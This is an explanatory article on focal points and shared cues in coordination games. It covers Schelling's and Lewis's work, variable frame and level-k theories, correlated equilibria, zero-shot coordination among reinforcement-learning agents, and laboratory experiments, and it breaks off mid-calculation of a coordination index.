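# Focal Points and Shared Cues in Multi-Agent Learning

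## Coordination problems and shared cues

A coordination problem arises when several people or machines would each benefit from making compatible choices, more than one combination of choices would work, and each must choose without knowing what the others will do. The best-known example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people must meet in New York City on a given day, but they have not been told where or when, have no prior understanding, and cannot communicate. Each knows that the other faces the same task. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) reported the answers of a small, informal sample from New Haven, Connecticut. An absolute majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon.

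In this game, meeting at Grand Central is no better than meeting at any street corner. Schelling called a place like Grand Central a focal point, meaning that players choose it because each expects the others to find it prominent. Its prominence depended on who was answering. In Steelman's interview *Thomas Schelling* (2005), he recalled that many of his respondents were students, at a time when most men and women in New England attended separate colleges. Couples met in New York, and the trains ran to Grand Central. When he later asked new students the same question, they almost never chose Grand Central.

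The station's reputation is a shared cue, meaning anything that all the agents, whether people or programs, can observe and use to choose their actions. Shared cues can produce cooperation, have no effect or mislead, depending first on the kind of game the agents are in.

### Games, equilibria and conventions

Game theory describes a situation by listing the players, their choices, and the payoff each player receives from every combination of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives a small version of the New York problem. A and B want to have dinner together at one of two restaurants and do not care which. In the payoff table, A chooses the row and B chooses the column. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

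| | Luigi's | Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a pure coordination game, in which the players want only to match. If each tosses a private coin, they meet half the time. With ten restaurants, random guessing would succeed one time in ten. People usually do better than chance. When Schelling asked his sample to name heads or tails, with a prize for matching, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails. Two people drawn at random from that group would match about three times in four.

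A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Both matching cells in the restaurant table are Nash equilibria. Equilibria can differ in value, as in the stag hunt, a game that goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
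| **Hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both hunters hunt the stag, one who switches to hare reduces their payoff from 2 to 1. If both hunt hares, one who switches to stag reduces their payoff from 1 to 0. Both patterns are therefore equilibria, although the first is better for everyone. We can use the definition of equilibrium to determine whether a pattern would last once the players expected it, but not which pattern they will come to expect.

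In a mixed-motive game the players gain from cooperating but their interests partly conflict. Suppose that A now prefers Luigi's and B prefers Fabio's, though each would still rather eat together than apart:

| | Luigi's | Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **Luigi's** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Schelling tested a game in which two players, A and B, each chose heads or tails. If both chose heads, A won $3 and B won $2. If both chose tails, the prizes were reversed, and if their choices differed, neither won anything. Heads was chosen by 16 of the 22 people in A's position and 15 of the 22 in B's position, even though B would have won more if both had chosen tails.

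Players' interests conflict more sharply in the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium of a single round leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) describe a similar conflict in a shared fishery in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, where each boat keeps the benefit of its own catch but all of them bear the loss of stock. Players in such games need a reason not to take more than their share, as well as a way to choose among several good patterns of behavior.

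A convention is a regular way of acting that works because others follow it too, even though another would have worked as well. Two people whose telephone call has dropped need a convention for who calls back. They fail to reconnect if both call, because each gets a busy signal, or if both wait. Each would also rather the other paid for the call.

| | Call back | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Call back** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
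| **Wait** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A rule that the original caller rings back would solve the problem, as would a rule that the other person does. Either rule relies on both people knowing who called whom, which is not part of the payoffs.

The philosopher David Lewis made this idea precise in 1969. He defined a convention as a regularity in a recurring situation that everyone conforms to and expects the others to conform to. Everyone must also have roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes, and must prefer that everyone conform if nearly everyone does. There must be at least one alternative regularity that they would likewise prefer everyone to follow if nearly everyone followed it. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the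 received view in philosophy.

Lewis's account is narrow for mixed-motive games because it requires each person to prefer that everyone conform. The economist Robert Sugden considers two people who want the same object, when a fight would be worse for each of them than giving way. The rule "fight if you already hold it, otherwise yield" can be self-sustaining, but no holder wants the other person to fight for their own possessions too. Sugden and others therefore drop Lewis's requirement. Research on learning agents needs this wider sense of convention because much of it concerns agents that compete for a common resource.

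### Agents that learn by reinforcement

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from trial and error rather than from a list of correct moves. At each step it receives an observation, chooses an action, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities of actions. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over a whole episode, such as one complete game.

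When several agents learn at once, each agent's reward depends on the policies of the others, which are also changing. An action that produced a high reward early in training may produce a low one later because a partner has changed its policy. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and it can keep agents adapting to one another without settling on stable policies.

In a coordination game, the same dependence can lead agents to make the same choice. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use the example of two agents who must pick the same card out of five without explicit communication. Suppose the cards differ only in colour, and a match earns 1 and a mismatch 0. At first both agents choose at random and match one time in five. If one agent picks green with probability *q*, its partner earns *q* on average by picking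 green. So if one agent happens to pick green slightly more often than any other colour, green becomes its partner's best choice. The partner then picks green more often, which gives the first agent more reason to pick it too. The pair ends up always choosing green, though another pair trained from a different random start may end up always choosing purple.

Training an agent with copies of itself, or with a fixed set of partners, goes by the name of self-play, and the self-play score measures how well agents do with those partners. Both pairs here have a perfect score of 1. The cross-play score measures how well agents from separate training runs, or from different developers, do when they first meet. Call the two agents from the first run A₁ and B₁, those from the second run A₂ and B₂, and write J for the average reward of a pair. Then

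cross-play score = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(A₂, B₁)].

An agent that always picks green will match an agent from another training run only if that agent also settled on green. If training is equally likely to settle on any of the five colours, one pairing in five will match on average, giving a mean score of 0.2 over many pairings. This is no better than random guessing, and the self-play score does not reveal it.

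The problem comes from a symmetry, a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. Swapping the names "green" and "purple" throughout changes no payoff, so the payoffs favour neither colour. Agents in one run can break the tie together by accident, but Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) observe in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that agents from separate runs have no guarantee of breaking it in the same way. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, but those are games of pure conflict, where an equilibrium strategy holds its value against any opponent. In a coordination game, an agent playing one equilibrium earns nothing with a partner playing another. Hu and colleagues use the term zero-shot coordination for the task of doing well with a partner from a separate run, with no chance to agree or adapt beforehand. Their practical example is self-driving cars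 built by different firms that meet in traffic.

### Four kinds of shared cue

An *arbitrary shared signal* has no prior meaning and no link to the task. Danassis and colleagues used a repeating sequence of integers, and suggest that the date or time would work equally well. They added the signal to what each simulated fishing agent observed, but did not change the rewards or the learning algorithm. Agents can then learn to fish when the signal takes some values and rest when it takes others. The idea comes from the correlated equilibrium in game theory, a rule that tells players how to act on the signals they receive, and that no player can gain by breaking alone.

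Some papers call such a signal a latent variable, which can be confusing because in statistics the term usually refers to something nobody observes directly, whereas here the agents do observe the signal. It is latent in the sense that it influences their choices without entering the payoffs, so someone who saw only the actions and rewards would find the actions correlated without seeing the cause. *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes the two agents' policies as π¹(a¹ | o¹, z) and π²(a² | o², z), where each action *a* depends on the agent's own observation *o* and on a random variable *z* that both agents receive. Each agent's remaining randomness is independent of the other's, and the shared *z* correlates their actions.

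A *salient feature* makes one option stand out to those who see it. Schelling found that prominence was not enough and that uniqueness also mattered. He gave people a map with a single house and many crossroads and asked them to choose a meeting place. All eleven who chose the house met there, while the four who chose crossroads went to four different ones. Salience also depends on the observer. For example, only someone trained in mathematics would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular area. Philosophers still dispute why noticing a feature should give anyone a reason to act on it. Hu and colleagues exclude such cues from their version of the problem because the cues draw on context that the players already share.

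A *posted rule* names an action in words or symbols that all the players can see. In one of Schelling's games, players had to pick the same letter out of five, and he imagined a sign on the wall with the words "In case of doubt always choose R". Players who understand the sign need no practice with it, but they must still expect the others to follow it. It does not matter who put the sign up or whether anyone would have preferred R. A fine for disobedience would make this a different case, because it would change the payoffs and could alter behaviour by itself.

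A *cue produced during the interaction* comes from what the agents do after they meet. Two strangers at the card table can each look at the card they intend to take, watch the other's eyes, and converge on one card. Psychologists call this mutually recognised focus "joint attention". *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning* (Lee, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to multi-agent reinforcement learning by encouraging agents to attend to the same elements of their environment at the same time. Unlike a date or a sign, a glance can change in response to the partner's, so the agents can correct a mismatch before they commit to a choice.

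### Learning together and meeting afterwards

Experiments with these cues address two questions. One is whether a cue helps agents that learn together, which researchers can test by comparing training with and without the cue. The cue needs no meaning at first, because the learners can give it one. In *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (2021), for example, teammates learned to attach a precise meaning to a potentially uninformative signal received at the start of each episode.

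The other question is whether the cue helps agents that first meet after training. It may not, even if it helps agents that train together. Suppose that both players in the card game also see a number from 1 to 5. One training run might produce the habit of taking green on 1 and purple on 2, and another run the reverse. Partners from the same run always match. But agents paired across many such runs, with every assignment of cards to numbers equally likely, still match only one time in five, whatever number is showing. Attention can fail in the same way. Benintendi and colleagues object that Lee and colleagues tested only agents that had trained together, and that such agents could learn to attend to some irrelevant spot as a private code.

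Schelling's respondents had not trained together and could not agree on a meeting place beforehand, so their success resembles a good cross-play score. But many came from the same colleges and had used the same station, and students without that experience did not give the same answer.

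## Why a cue that leaves payoffs unchanged can change behaviour

When A and B want only to eat together, A's best choice of restaurant depends on where B is likely to go. Even if the food, the prices and the pleasure of B's company stay the same, that choice can change if A comes to believe that B is more likely to be at one restaurant than at the other. A cue that both can see may lead each to think the other is more likely to be at that restaurant.

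Theorists have approached this in two ways. Theories of salience explain why players might converge on an option that stands out, such as a landmark. The theory of correlated equilibrium describes which patterns of play people could sustain by following a signal that varies, such as a coin toss. Both kinds of cue can bring people to the same place, but a coin toss is useful because it changes that place from day to day, which a landmark does not.

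### Prominence and precedent

Schelling begins with a man who has lost his wife in a department store. She will go wherever she predicts that he will go, so each has to find a place so obvious that the other will be sure it is obvious to both. When people simply pick a positive number, they tend to name 3, 7, 13, 100 or 1. When Schelling asked people to name the same number as everyone else, the most common answer was 1, which two-fifths of them gave. Many numbers are appealing, so appeal doesn't settle which one to name, but 1 stands out as the smallest positive whole number.

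Irrelevant facts can create a focal point, but adding more of them can remove it. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two people with yearly incomes of $100 and $150 owe a joint tax of $25. Each writes down a share to pay without consulting the other, and if the shares add up to less than $25, each must pay the whole amount. Any division that adds up to $25 avoids this penalty, whatever the incomes are. Of the 16 people he asked, 12 divided the tax in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When he added details about family size and spending habits, the incomes no longer stood out, and most people chose an equal split.

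Prominence can also settle who makes the greater effort. Schelling imagined two parachutists, A and B, who must find each other but dislike walking. In one version, only A could tell where the other had landed, and both knew this, so B's landing place was the only one of the two that both could locate. Most people in B's position stayed put, and nearly all of those in A's position walked the whole way.

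Lewis's *Convention* (1969) describes reasoning that could lead to such choices. Suppose A expects B to expect A to go to Luigi's. If A also believes that B is rational and wants to match, A can infer that B will go to Luigi's, so A should go there too. Lewis calls A's belief about B's expectation a second-order expectation. A belief about someone's second-order expectation is a third-order one, and so on. Each order can give A a separate reason for the same choice. Lewis thought that people rarely have expectations above about the fourth order, and that ordinary situations usually support the lower ones directly, so people don't have to derive them from much higher ones.

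Salience is one possible source of these expectations. People may tend to pick whatever stands out when they have no better reason for choosing. Or they may only expect one another to do this, or expect one another to expect it. Once people have these expectations, it no longer matters whether anyone has the tendency.

Lewis treats precedent as a kind of salience, because an option stands out when it worked last time. But a single precedent can be ambiguous. Suppose A called B yesterday, the line dropped, and A called back. Today B calls A and the line drops again. "A calls back" and "the original caller calls back" both fit what worked yesterday, but A should call today under the first rule and B under the second. Several cases with different callers would settle which rule to follow. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where local calls used to be cut off without warning after three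 minutes, residents came to expect the original caller to call back. Lewis adds that every precedent resembles a new situation in countless ways, most of which would seem artificial to us. People can use precedents only because they mostly notice the same resemblances and ignore the rest.

The precedent need not be real. If one person tells another a story about friends who lost each other in the subway and met again at Charles Street, the teller and the listener might both go there when they are separated. After enough repetitions the pattern sustains itself, because people conform when they expect others to, and their conformity strengthens that expectation.

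### Frames and the ten blocks

Neither Schelling nor Lewis gives a way to calculate how much a salient feature should help. The economist Michael Bacharach developed variable frame theory to do this. A player's frame is the set of features the player has in mind when choosing. *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points* (Bacharach and Bernasconi, 1997) describes play as rational within the frame, but says that perception and other non-rational characteristics determine the frame.

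Bacharach and Stahl (1997), in *Variable-Frame Level-N Theory*, illustrate the idea with a row of bottles, one of which has a different shape. The same reasoning applies to ten wooden blocks, one with an unusual grain. Two players each pick a block, and both win 1 if they pick the same one. A player who overlooks the grain sees ten blocks and can only pick one at random. A player who notices it has three options: take the odd block, pick one of the nine plain blocks at random, or pick any of the ten at random. If both players notice the grain, each wins the following on average:

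| | Odd block | A plain block | Any block |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Odd block** | 1 | 0 | 1/10 |
| **A plain block** | 0 | 1/9 | 1/10 |
| **Any block** | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |

All the blocks pay the same, but two players who both aim for "the odd block" are certain to match, while two who both aim for "a plain block" match one time in nine. The grain can change what players choose without changing the payoffs because it gives them a description that fits only one block.

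Now suppose that each player notices the grain with probability 0.5, independently of the other. Those who notice it take the odd block and the rest pick at random. With probability 0.25 both players notice, and they match for certain. With probability 0.75 at least one of them is picking at random, so they match one time in ten. Altogether they match with probability

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325,

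compared with 0.10 if all the blocks looked alike. For K options and a probability v of noticing, the formula is v² + (1 − v²)/K. Because v is squared, a feature that most people miss does very little. If only one player in five notices the grain, the pair matches with probability 0.136.

In this theory, a player cannot suspect that a partner has noticed a distinction the player has missed, because suspecting it would mean having the distinction in mind. People who overlook the grain therefore don't realise that a partner may be relying on them to notice it. Those who notice it have to guess how many others do. Bacharach and Stahl allow for "noticer bias", a tendency to misjudge how many people share one's own way of classifying things, and cite experimental evidence that people overestimate this number.

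This uncertainty produces a trade-off, which Bacharach and Bernasconi derive for players who can hope to match only by picking at random within a group. A smaller group gives a better chance of picking the same object, but the partner may not know that the group exists. Suppose everyone can see that three of ten blocks are red and seven are blue, and two of the blue blocks are faintly scratched. Players who miss the scratches pick a red block, and two players who both choose red match one time in three. A player who has seen the scratches can pick a scratched block instead, which matches half the time if the partner has seen them too and does the same, and never otherwise. The scratched pair is the better target only if the partner notices it with a probability above two-thirds.

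Extra features can also give players too many ways to match. If all ten blocks had different colours, players who both chose "the green block" would be certain to match, but so would players who both chose "the yellow block" or any other. Bacharach excludes such solutions by a principle of symmetry, because colour divides the blocks into ten groups of one and so gives a player no reason to expect one colour over another. The principle does not exclude the odd block, because that block is the only one of its kind when the players sort the blocks by grain.

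### Why choose the better equilibrium?

This argument does not rule out both players choosing plain blocks. In the table above, choosing a plain block is the best reply to a partner who does the same, so two players who expect each other to avoid the odd block have no reason to change, even though they will usually pick different blocks. Variable frame theory excludes this outcome by assuming that players choose the equilibrium that is better for both. Daskalova and Vriend (2021), in *Learning Frames*, point out that much of the literature on focal points makes the same assumption under different names.

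Sugden and Bacharach defend it by appealing to team reasoning. An individual reasoner asks, "What should I do, given what my partner will do?" In the game above, the answer depends on a prediction the player may not have. A team reasoner asks, "What should we do?", finds the rule that would be best for the pair if both followed it, and does their part. If both players have noticed the grain, the best rule is to take the odd block.

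Team reasoning is persuasive in pure coordination games, where the players agree on what the team should want. It is less helpful if several rules are equally good, as with ten coloured blocks, none of which has an unusual grain. If the players' interests conflict, they also need to agree on how the team should weigh one member's gain against another's. A player who reasons as a member of a team can also lose by doing so if their partner does not.

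Level-k reasoning requires less agreement between the players. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the partner. A level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player makes the best reply to some mixture of the lower levels, and so on. In the usual version, level-0 players pick each object with equal probability. Bacharach and Stahl show that this gives no focal point, because level-1 players then have no reason to favour any object, and neither do players at higher levels.

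They therefore change the model slightly so that level-0 players pick at random among the categories they have in mind. Someone who divides the blocks into "odd" and "plain" takes the odd block half the time. If half of the level-0 players think this way and the rest see ten separate blocks, level-0 players choose the odd block 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 30 per cent of the time, and each plain block about 8 per cent. Two of them match only about 14 per cent of the time. But this small bias gives a level-1 player who notices the grain a clear best reply, which is to take the odd block every time. If half of the level-1 players notice it and the rest pick at random, two of them match 32.5 per cent of the time, as before, which is more than twice the level-0 rate.

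The two accounts agree here but predict different choices in other games. Suppose one of three bottles has an odd shape. A match on the odd bottle pays 0.51, and a match on either ordinary bottle pays 1. If both players aim for an ordinary bottle, they match half the time and average 0.50, so under the rational version of variable frame theory both should take the odd one. But for a level-1 player who can also tell the ordinary bottles apart, an ordinary bottle is the better choice if she thinks there is even a 5 per cent chance that her partner sees three separate bottles and picks among them evenly. Experimenters can use such games to test the theories against each other.

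### Learning which features to use

In these models each player arrives with a frame. Daskalova and Vriend instead model agents that can use several frames from the start and learn by trial and error which to rely on. In every round an agent meets a randomly chosen partner. The agent picks a frame, then a category within that frame, then an action at random within that category. It observes only its own payoff, and adjusts the strength of the frame and of the category it has just used:

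new strength = (1 − α) × old strength + α × payoff.

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the latest round gets. The agent chooses each frame with a probability proportional to e^(β × strength), and chooses categories the same way, so a larger β makes it favour past successes more strongly. It forms no explicit beliefs about what its partner has noticed or expects.

Daskalova and Vriend apply the model to a game in which one player chooses among 15 rows and the other among 15 columns. Thirty of the 225 cells pay both players 100, two in every row and two in every column, and the rest pay nothing. The designers of the game then lowered the payoff in one of the thirty cells, for example to 87. That cell stands out because it is slightly worse than the other 29, and it is no longer an equilibrium, since either player could get 100 by moving alone to another cell. If both try that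 at once, both get nothing. The cue does change one payoff here, but a payoff of 87 would not make the cell a better target than the 29 that pay 100 if the players could tell those apart as easily.

An agent using the coarsest frame treats all 15 actions as the same, and two such agents average 13.28. A slightly finer frame separates the action leading to the odd cell from the other 14. Two agents who both use this frame and choose the odd cell get 87. The next frame also separates the action by which one agent could move from 87 to 100. The finest frame puts each of the 15 actions in its own category.

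Daskalova and Vriend fitted the model to data from a laboratory experiment and found the best match at α = 0.7 and β = 5, with payoffs rescaled from 0 to 1 and all strengths starting at 0.1. With these values, agents learn and forget quickly. One success at the odd cell raises a category's strength from 0.10 to 0.64, and a miss on the next attempt lowers it to 0.19. Over fifty rounds, the simulated agents came to rely on the two intermediate frames and used the coarsest and finest frames less.

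The finest frame contains the most rewarding equilibria, so it would look best in an analysis that ignores learning. But an agent using it has to try out 15 categories while its partners are also changing. With only two categories, an agent soon learns which is better, and because one of them contains a single action, two agents who both choose that category always take the same action. A version of the model without frames could not account for the experimental results.

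The learning model still depends on a list of features that the modeller supplies, and Daskalova and Vriend assume that every agent can recognise all of them. The formal theories of salience have the same limitation. We can use them to calculate how well the players should do if we know who notices what, but not to predict what will stand out to a particular group of people. Schelling thought that reasoning alone could not settle this, and that this part of game theory would always depend on experiments.

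### Does a rational player have a reason to follow a label?

Some philosophers doubt that salience gives rational players any reason to act. Gilbert (1989), in *Rationality and Salience*, imagines a kidnapper holding two strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells. Each prisoner has four buttons, coloured red, blue, yellow and purple, and both will go free only if they press the same colour. Both then hear a radio report about a presidential birthday party where the tablecloths, clothes and food are all red. Red now stands out for both, and each knows this.

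Sally should press red if Joe will, but Joe is in the same position. However far she follows his reasoning, she reaches only conditional conclusions. She could resolve this if she knew that people usually choose what stands out, but that is an additional fact about people, and it follows neither from Joe's rationality nor from the prominence of red. Gilbert also considers a radio report that both prisoners have a phobia of red and will avoid it whatever the consequences. Red would then stand out even more, but neither prisoner would have a reason to press it.

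The philosopher Jane Heal argued that choosing what stands out is the only way to match, or at least the easiest and most reliable way, and that this is reason enough to choose it. Gilbert replies that pressing blue would work just as well if both players did it. She adds that even if only salience could help two rational players, this does not show that it does. In *Rationality, coordination, and convention* (1990) she extends the argument to precedent. She argues that a past success does not determine what rational players should do either, and that they may need commitments like those an agreement creates.

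Schelling had already argued on practical grounds that players should respond to labels, as they in fact do. He held that a theory of correct play must recommend strategies at least as good as those people find without it. A theory that forbids players to use labels leaves them to chance. Gilbert accepts that everyone would do better by following the rule "choose what stands out". She objects that rationality alone does not ensure that everyone follows it, so Sally still has no guarantee that Joe will.

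Even a small chance that Joe will favour red gives Sally a reason to press it. Suppose she thinks it 99 per cent likely that he will press one of the four buttons at random, and 1 per cent likely that he will press red simply because he has just heard about it. Red then gives her a 25.75 per cent chance of matching, and every other colour 24.75 per cent. That 1 per cent comes from ordinary experience of other people, not from the definition of rationality. Bacharach and Stahl take this approach, starting from a population in which some people lean towards the salient option without thinking, rather than asking what two perfectly rational players would do.

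*Coordination and Hyperrationality*, a reply to Gilbert, concedes that players who are rational in the strict game-theoretic sense may fail to coordinate, but argues that fully rational players can succeed by using choices that rationality permits but does not require.

In *Salience reasoning in coordination games*, Schönherr (2021) accepts that players can reason from salience, but rejects the layers of expectation that Lewis added. Two friends who want to have lunch together have always gone to McDonald's rather than Wendy's. One of them can infer from this habit that the other will go to McDonald's today. But if she believes that he will go wherever he expects to find her, her only evidence about where he will be is what he expects, and she can no longer infer it directly from the habit. Schönherr compares this with a chair that looks red. Once we learn that a red light is shining on it,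 its appearance is no longer a reason to think that it is red. He concludes that players may reason from salience only while they suspend judgement about what others expect of them.

Lewis held the opposite view, that more orders of expectation strengthen the case for following a cue. If Schönherr is right, simpler reasoners have an advantage. A level-1 player meets his condition automatically, because she assumes her partner has no expectations. On either view, each player needs both a visible cue and some reason to think the other will act on it. In practice, that reason comes from experience with the people or programs involved.

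### Signals that correlate choices

When interests conflict, a fixed focal point favours the same player every time, which a varying signal can avoid. In the version of the restaurant game where A prefers Luigi's and B prefers Fabio's, each gets 2 for meeting at their favourite, 1 for meeting at the other place, and 0 for eating alone. If Luigi's is the focal point, A gets 2 and B gets 1 at every meal.

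Without a cue, the players can do equally well on average by choosing at random. In the equilibrium where both do this, each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. B is at Luigi's one time in three, so A averages 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 by going there and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 by going to Fabio's, and has no reason to change. But the two meet only four times in nine. If they instead both watch a coin toss, and go to Luigi's on heads and Fabio's on tails, they always meet and each averages (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. Neither wants to break the rule after seeing the coin, because a player who did would eat alone and get a payoff of 0.

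Robert Aumann generalised this idea in 1974 as correlated equilibrium. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, explain it with a mediator who draws a combination of actions from a known probability distribution and tells each player only their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if every player does at least as well by following each recommendation as by taking any other action, provided the partner follows too. If p(a, b) is the probability that the mediator recommends *a* to player 1 and *b* to player 2, and u₁ is player 1's payoff, then for every recommended action *a* and every alternative *a′*,

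Σ_b p(a, b) × [u₁(a, b) − u₁(a′, b)] ≥ 0,

with a corresponding condition for player 2. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which one player's recommendation carries no information about the other's.

The mediator can achieve more than a coin toss in the game of Chicken. Two drivers approach a narrow bridge, and each can insist on going first or yield:

| | Insist | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Insist** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
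| **Yield** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

If the drivers choose independently and follow the same strategy, each insists with probability 1/3 in equilibrium. Insisting then gives an average payoff of 7 × 2/3 = 4.67, and yielding gives 2 × 1/3 + 6 × 2/3 = 4.67. A public coin that decides who goes first prevents crashes, but gives each driver an average of only (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5. This is slightly worse than having no signal, because the coin also rules out the outcome in which both yield, which has the largest total payoff.

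A mediator now chooses one of three outcomes with equal probability: the first driver insists and the second yields, the reverse, or both yield. Each driver hears only their own recommendation. A driver who hears "insist" knows that the other has heard "yield", so insisting gives 7 and yielding gives 6. For a driver who hears "yield", the other is equally likely to yield or insist, so yielding gives an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and insisting gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both drivers therefore follow the advice, and each averages (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5.

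The scheme works only if the mediator tells each driver their recommendation privately. If the mediator announced "both yield" in public, each driver would know that the other was about to yield, and would do better to insist. The mediator also can't recommend that both yield more than half the time, if the rest is split evenly between the two outcomes in which only one driver yields. Beyond that limit, a driver who heard "yield" would do better on average to insist. When the mediator recommends that both yield exactly half the time, each driver averages 5.25.

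Whether a public coin beats independent choice depends on the payoffs. In Duffy and Feltovich's version of Chicken, if one driver insists and the other yields, the first gets 9 and the second gets 3. If both yield, each gets 7. The table compares average payoffs per driver in the two versions. In the last row, the mediator recommends that both drivers insist one time in five, that only the first insists two times in five, and that only the second insists two times in five.

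| How the drivers choose | Payoffs 7, 2 and 6 | Payoffs 9, 3 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mixing | 4.67 | 5.40 |
| Public coin | 4.50 | 6.00 |
| Private advice, never "both insist" | 5.00 | 6.33 |
| Private advice, sometimes "both insist" | 3.60 | 4.80 |

The last row is a correlated equilibrium in both games, even though following the mediator sometimes makes the drivers crash. In Duffy and Feltovich's version, a driver who hears "insist" knows that the other will yield two times in three, so insisting earns an average of 6 and yielding earns 5.67. A player can therefore have good reason to follow a signal that leaves everyone worse off than they would be without it. Duffy and Feltovich tested in the laboratory whether people follow such advice.

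Economists call a closely related situation a sunspot equilibrium. People condition their choices on a public event that affects neither their resources nor their preferences, and the event matters only because they all act as if it matters. Suppose the two hunters in the stag hunt go after stags when they can see spots on the sun and after hares when they cannot. Each gets 2 on a stag day and 1 on a hare day, and whoever departs from the rule alone does worse that day. If spots appear half the time, each averages 1.5. They would each get 2 every day if both always hunted stags, but neither can bring about that change alone.

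### Which rule will the players adopt?

Like other equilibrium conditions, those for a correlated equilibrium leave open which rule people will come to expect. Even the coin toss between two restaurants allows four rules:

| On heads | On tails | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luigi's | Luigi's | 2 | 1 |
| Fabio's | Fabio's | 1 | 2 |
| Luigi's | Fabio's | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fabio's | Luigi's | 1.5 | 1.5 |

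All four are equilibria. The two that ignore the coin are as stable as the others, because a player gains nothing by watching a coin that the partner ignores. The players could also ignore the coin and keep mixing independently, earning 2/3 each on average. Duffy and Feltovich point out that every Nash equilibrium of the original game has a matching equilibrium in which all players ignore the mediator.

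Aumann argued in 1987 that rational players' actions will form a correlated equilibrium if the players share a common prior, that is, if they start from the same probabilities for every relevant event. The economist Faruk Gul objected in 1998 that such agreement is hard to justify and that theorists should model how players reach it. Players can reach it through a mediator who announces the probabilities in advance. They may also learn a shared rule through repeated experience, as in the algorithms that train agents alongside an arbitrary signal.

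Salience can help people settle on the same rule for using a coin flip. If someone prints "Luigi's" on one face of the coin and "Fabio's" on the other, the obvious rule is to go to the restaurant that lands face up, and two strangers might well follow it at their first meeting. With an ordinary coin, nothing links heads to either restaurant, so two groups may settle on opposite rules, just as separate training runs can. If a member of one group then arranges to eat with a member of the other and both follow their own group's rule, they go to different restaurants every time and get nothing. They would have averaged 2/3 by ignoring the coin and mixing independently.

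## Laboratory experiments with people

To test whether strangers use the same rule when they first meet, an experimenter can pair people who cannot communicate, pay them for compatible choices, and change the labels or signals they see. Changing the labels gives a cleaner test than changing the payoffs. People may choose an equal or efficient outcome because they like it, as *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* points out, but they are much less likely to choose a label for that reason.

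### Labels in pure coordination games

When two people try to name the same city and both say Paris, each may have said the first city that came to mind, expected the other to do so, or looked for the answer that would work best for them as a pair. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, developed a way to distinguish these explanations. Participants pick any option they like, then earn money if they guess what someone else picked. An option has primary salience if it appeals to many people when they are just picking, and secondary salience if people choose it because they expect it to appeal to others.

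In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) gave people in Amsterdam and Nottingham one of three instructions: pick an option, guess what another person picked, or coordinate with another person. If people coordinate by level-k reasoning, their choices should closely resemble the guesses. Team reasoners should choose an option that stands out, even if hardly anyone would pick it for its own sake.

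One of the Amsterdam lists was Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, and Mannheim is the only one that is not a capital. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (2024), Gneezy and Rottenstreich report that 17 per cent of the people who were guessing chose Mannheim, compared with 44 per cent of those who were trying to coordinate. A Nottingham list contained Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome. Calais is the only one of these that is not a capital, but 51 per cent of the people who were guessing and 61 per cent of those who were trying to coordinate chose Paris.

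Bardsley and colleagues found strong support for team reasoning in one experiment and for cognitive hierarchy theory, which includes level-k reasoning, in the other. They credited their participants with some skill, since most people at each site shared a method of finding a focal point. But the two sites, Nottingham and Amsterdam, had different lists, so the contrast may come from the questions as much as from the people. Success rates also differed, as two people drawn from the Nottingham group would both say Paris about 37 per cent of the time, while two from Amsterdam would both say Mannheim about 19 per cent of the time. Researchers have since put the same questions to language models.

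Adding up these chances over every option on a list gives the coordination index, which is the probability that two people drawn at random from a group made the same choice. If *m_j* of the *n* people chose option *j*, the index is

c = Σ_j m_j(m_j − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

The 1 comes off because nobody plays against themselves. Gneezy and Rottenstreich, for example, offered students in San Diego $5 for matching a partner on one of three names: James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, who are two of the lesser-known American presidents, and the Chinese city of Tianjin. Of the 75 students, 48 chose Tianjin, 16 Buchanan and 11 Pierce. The index is therefore

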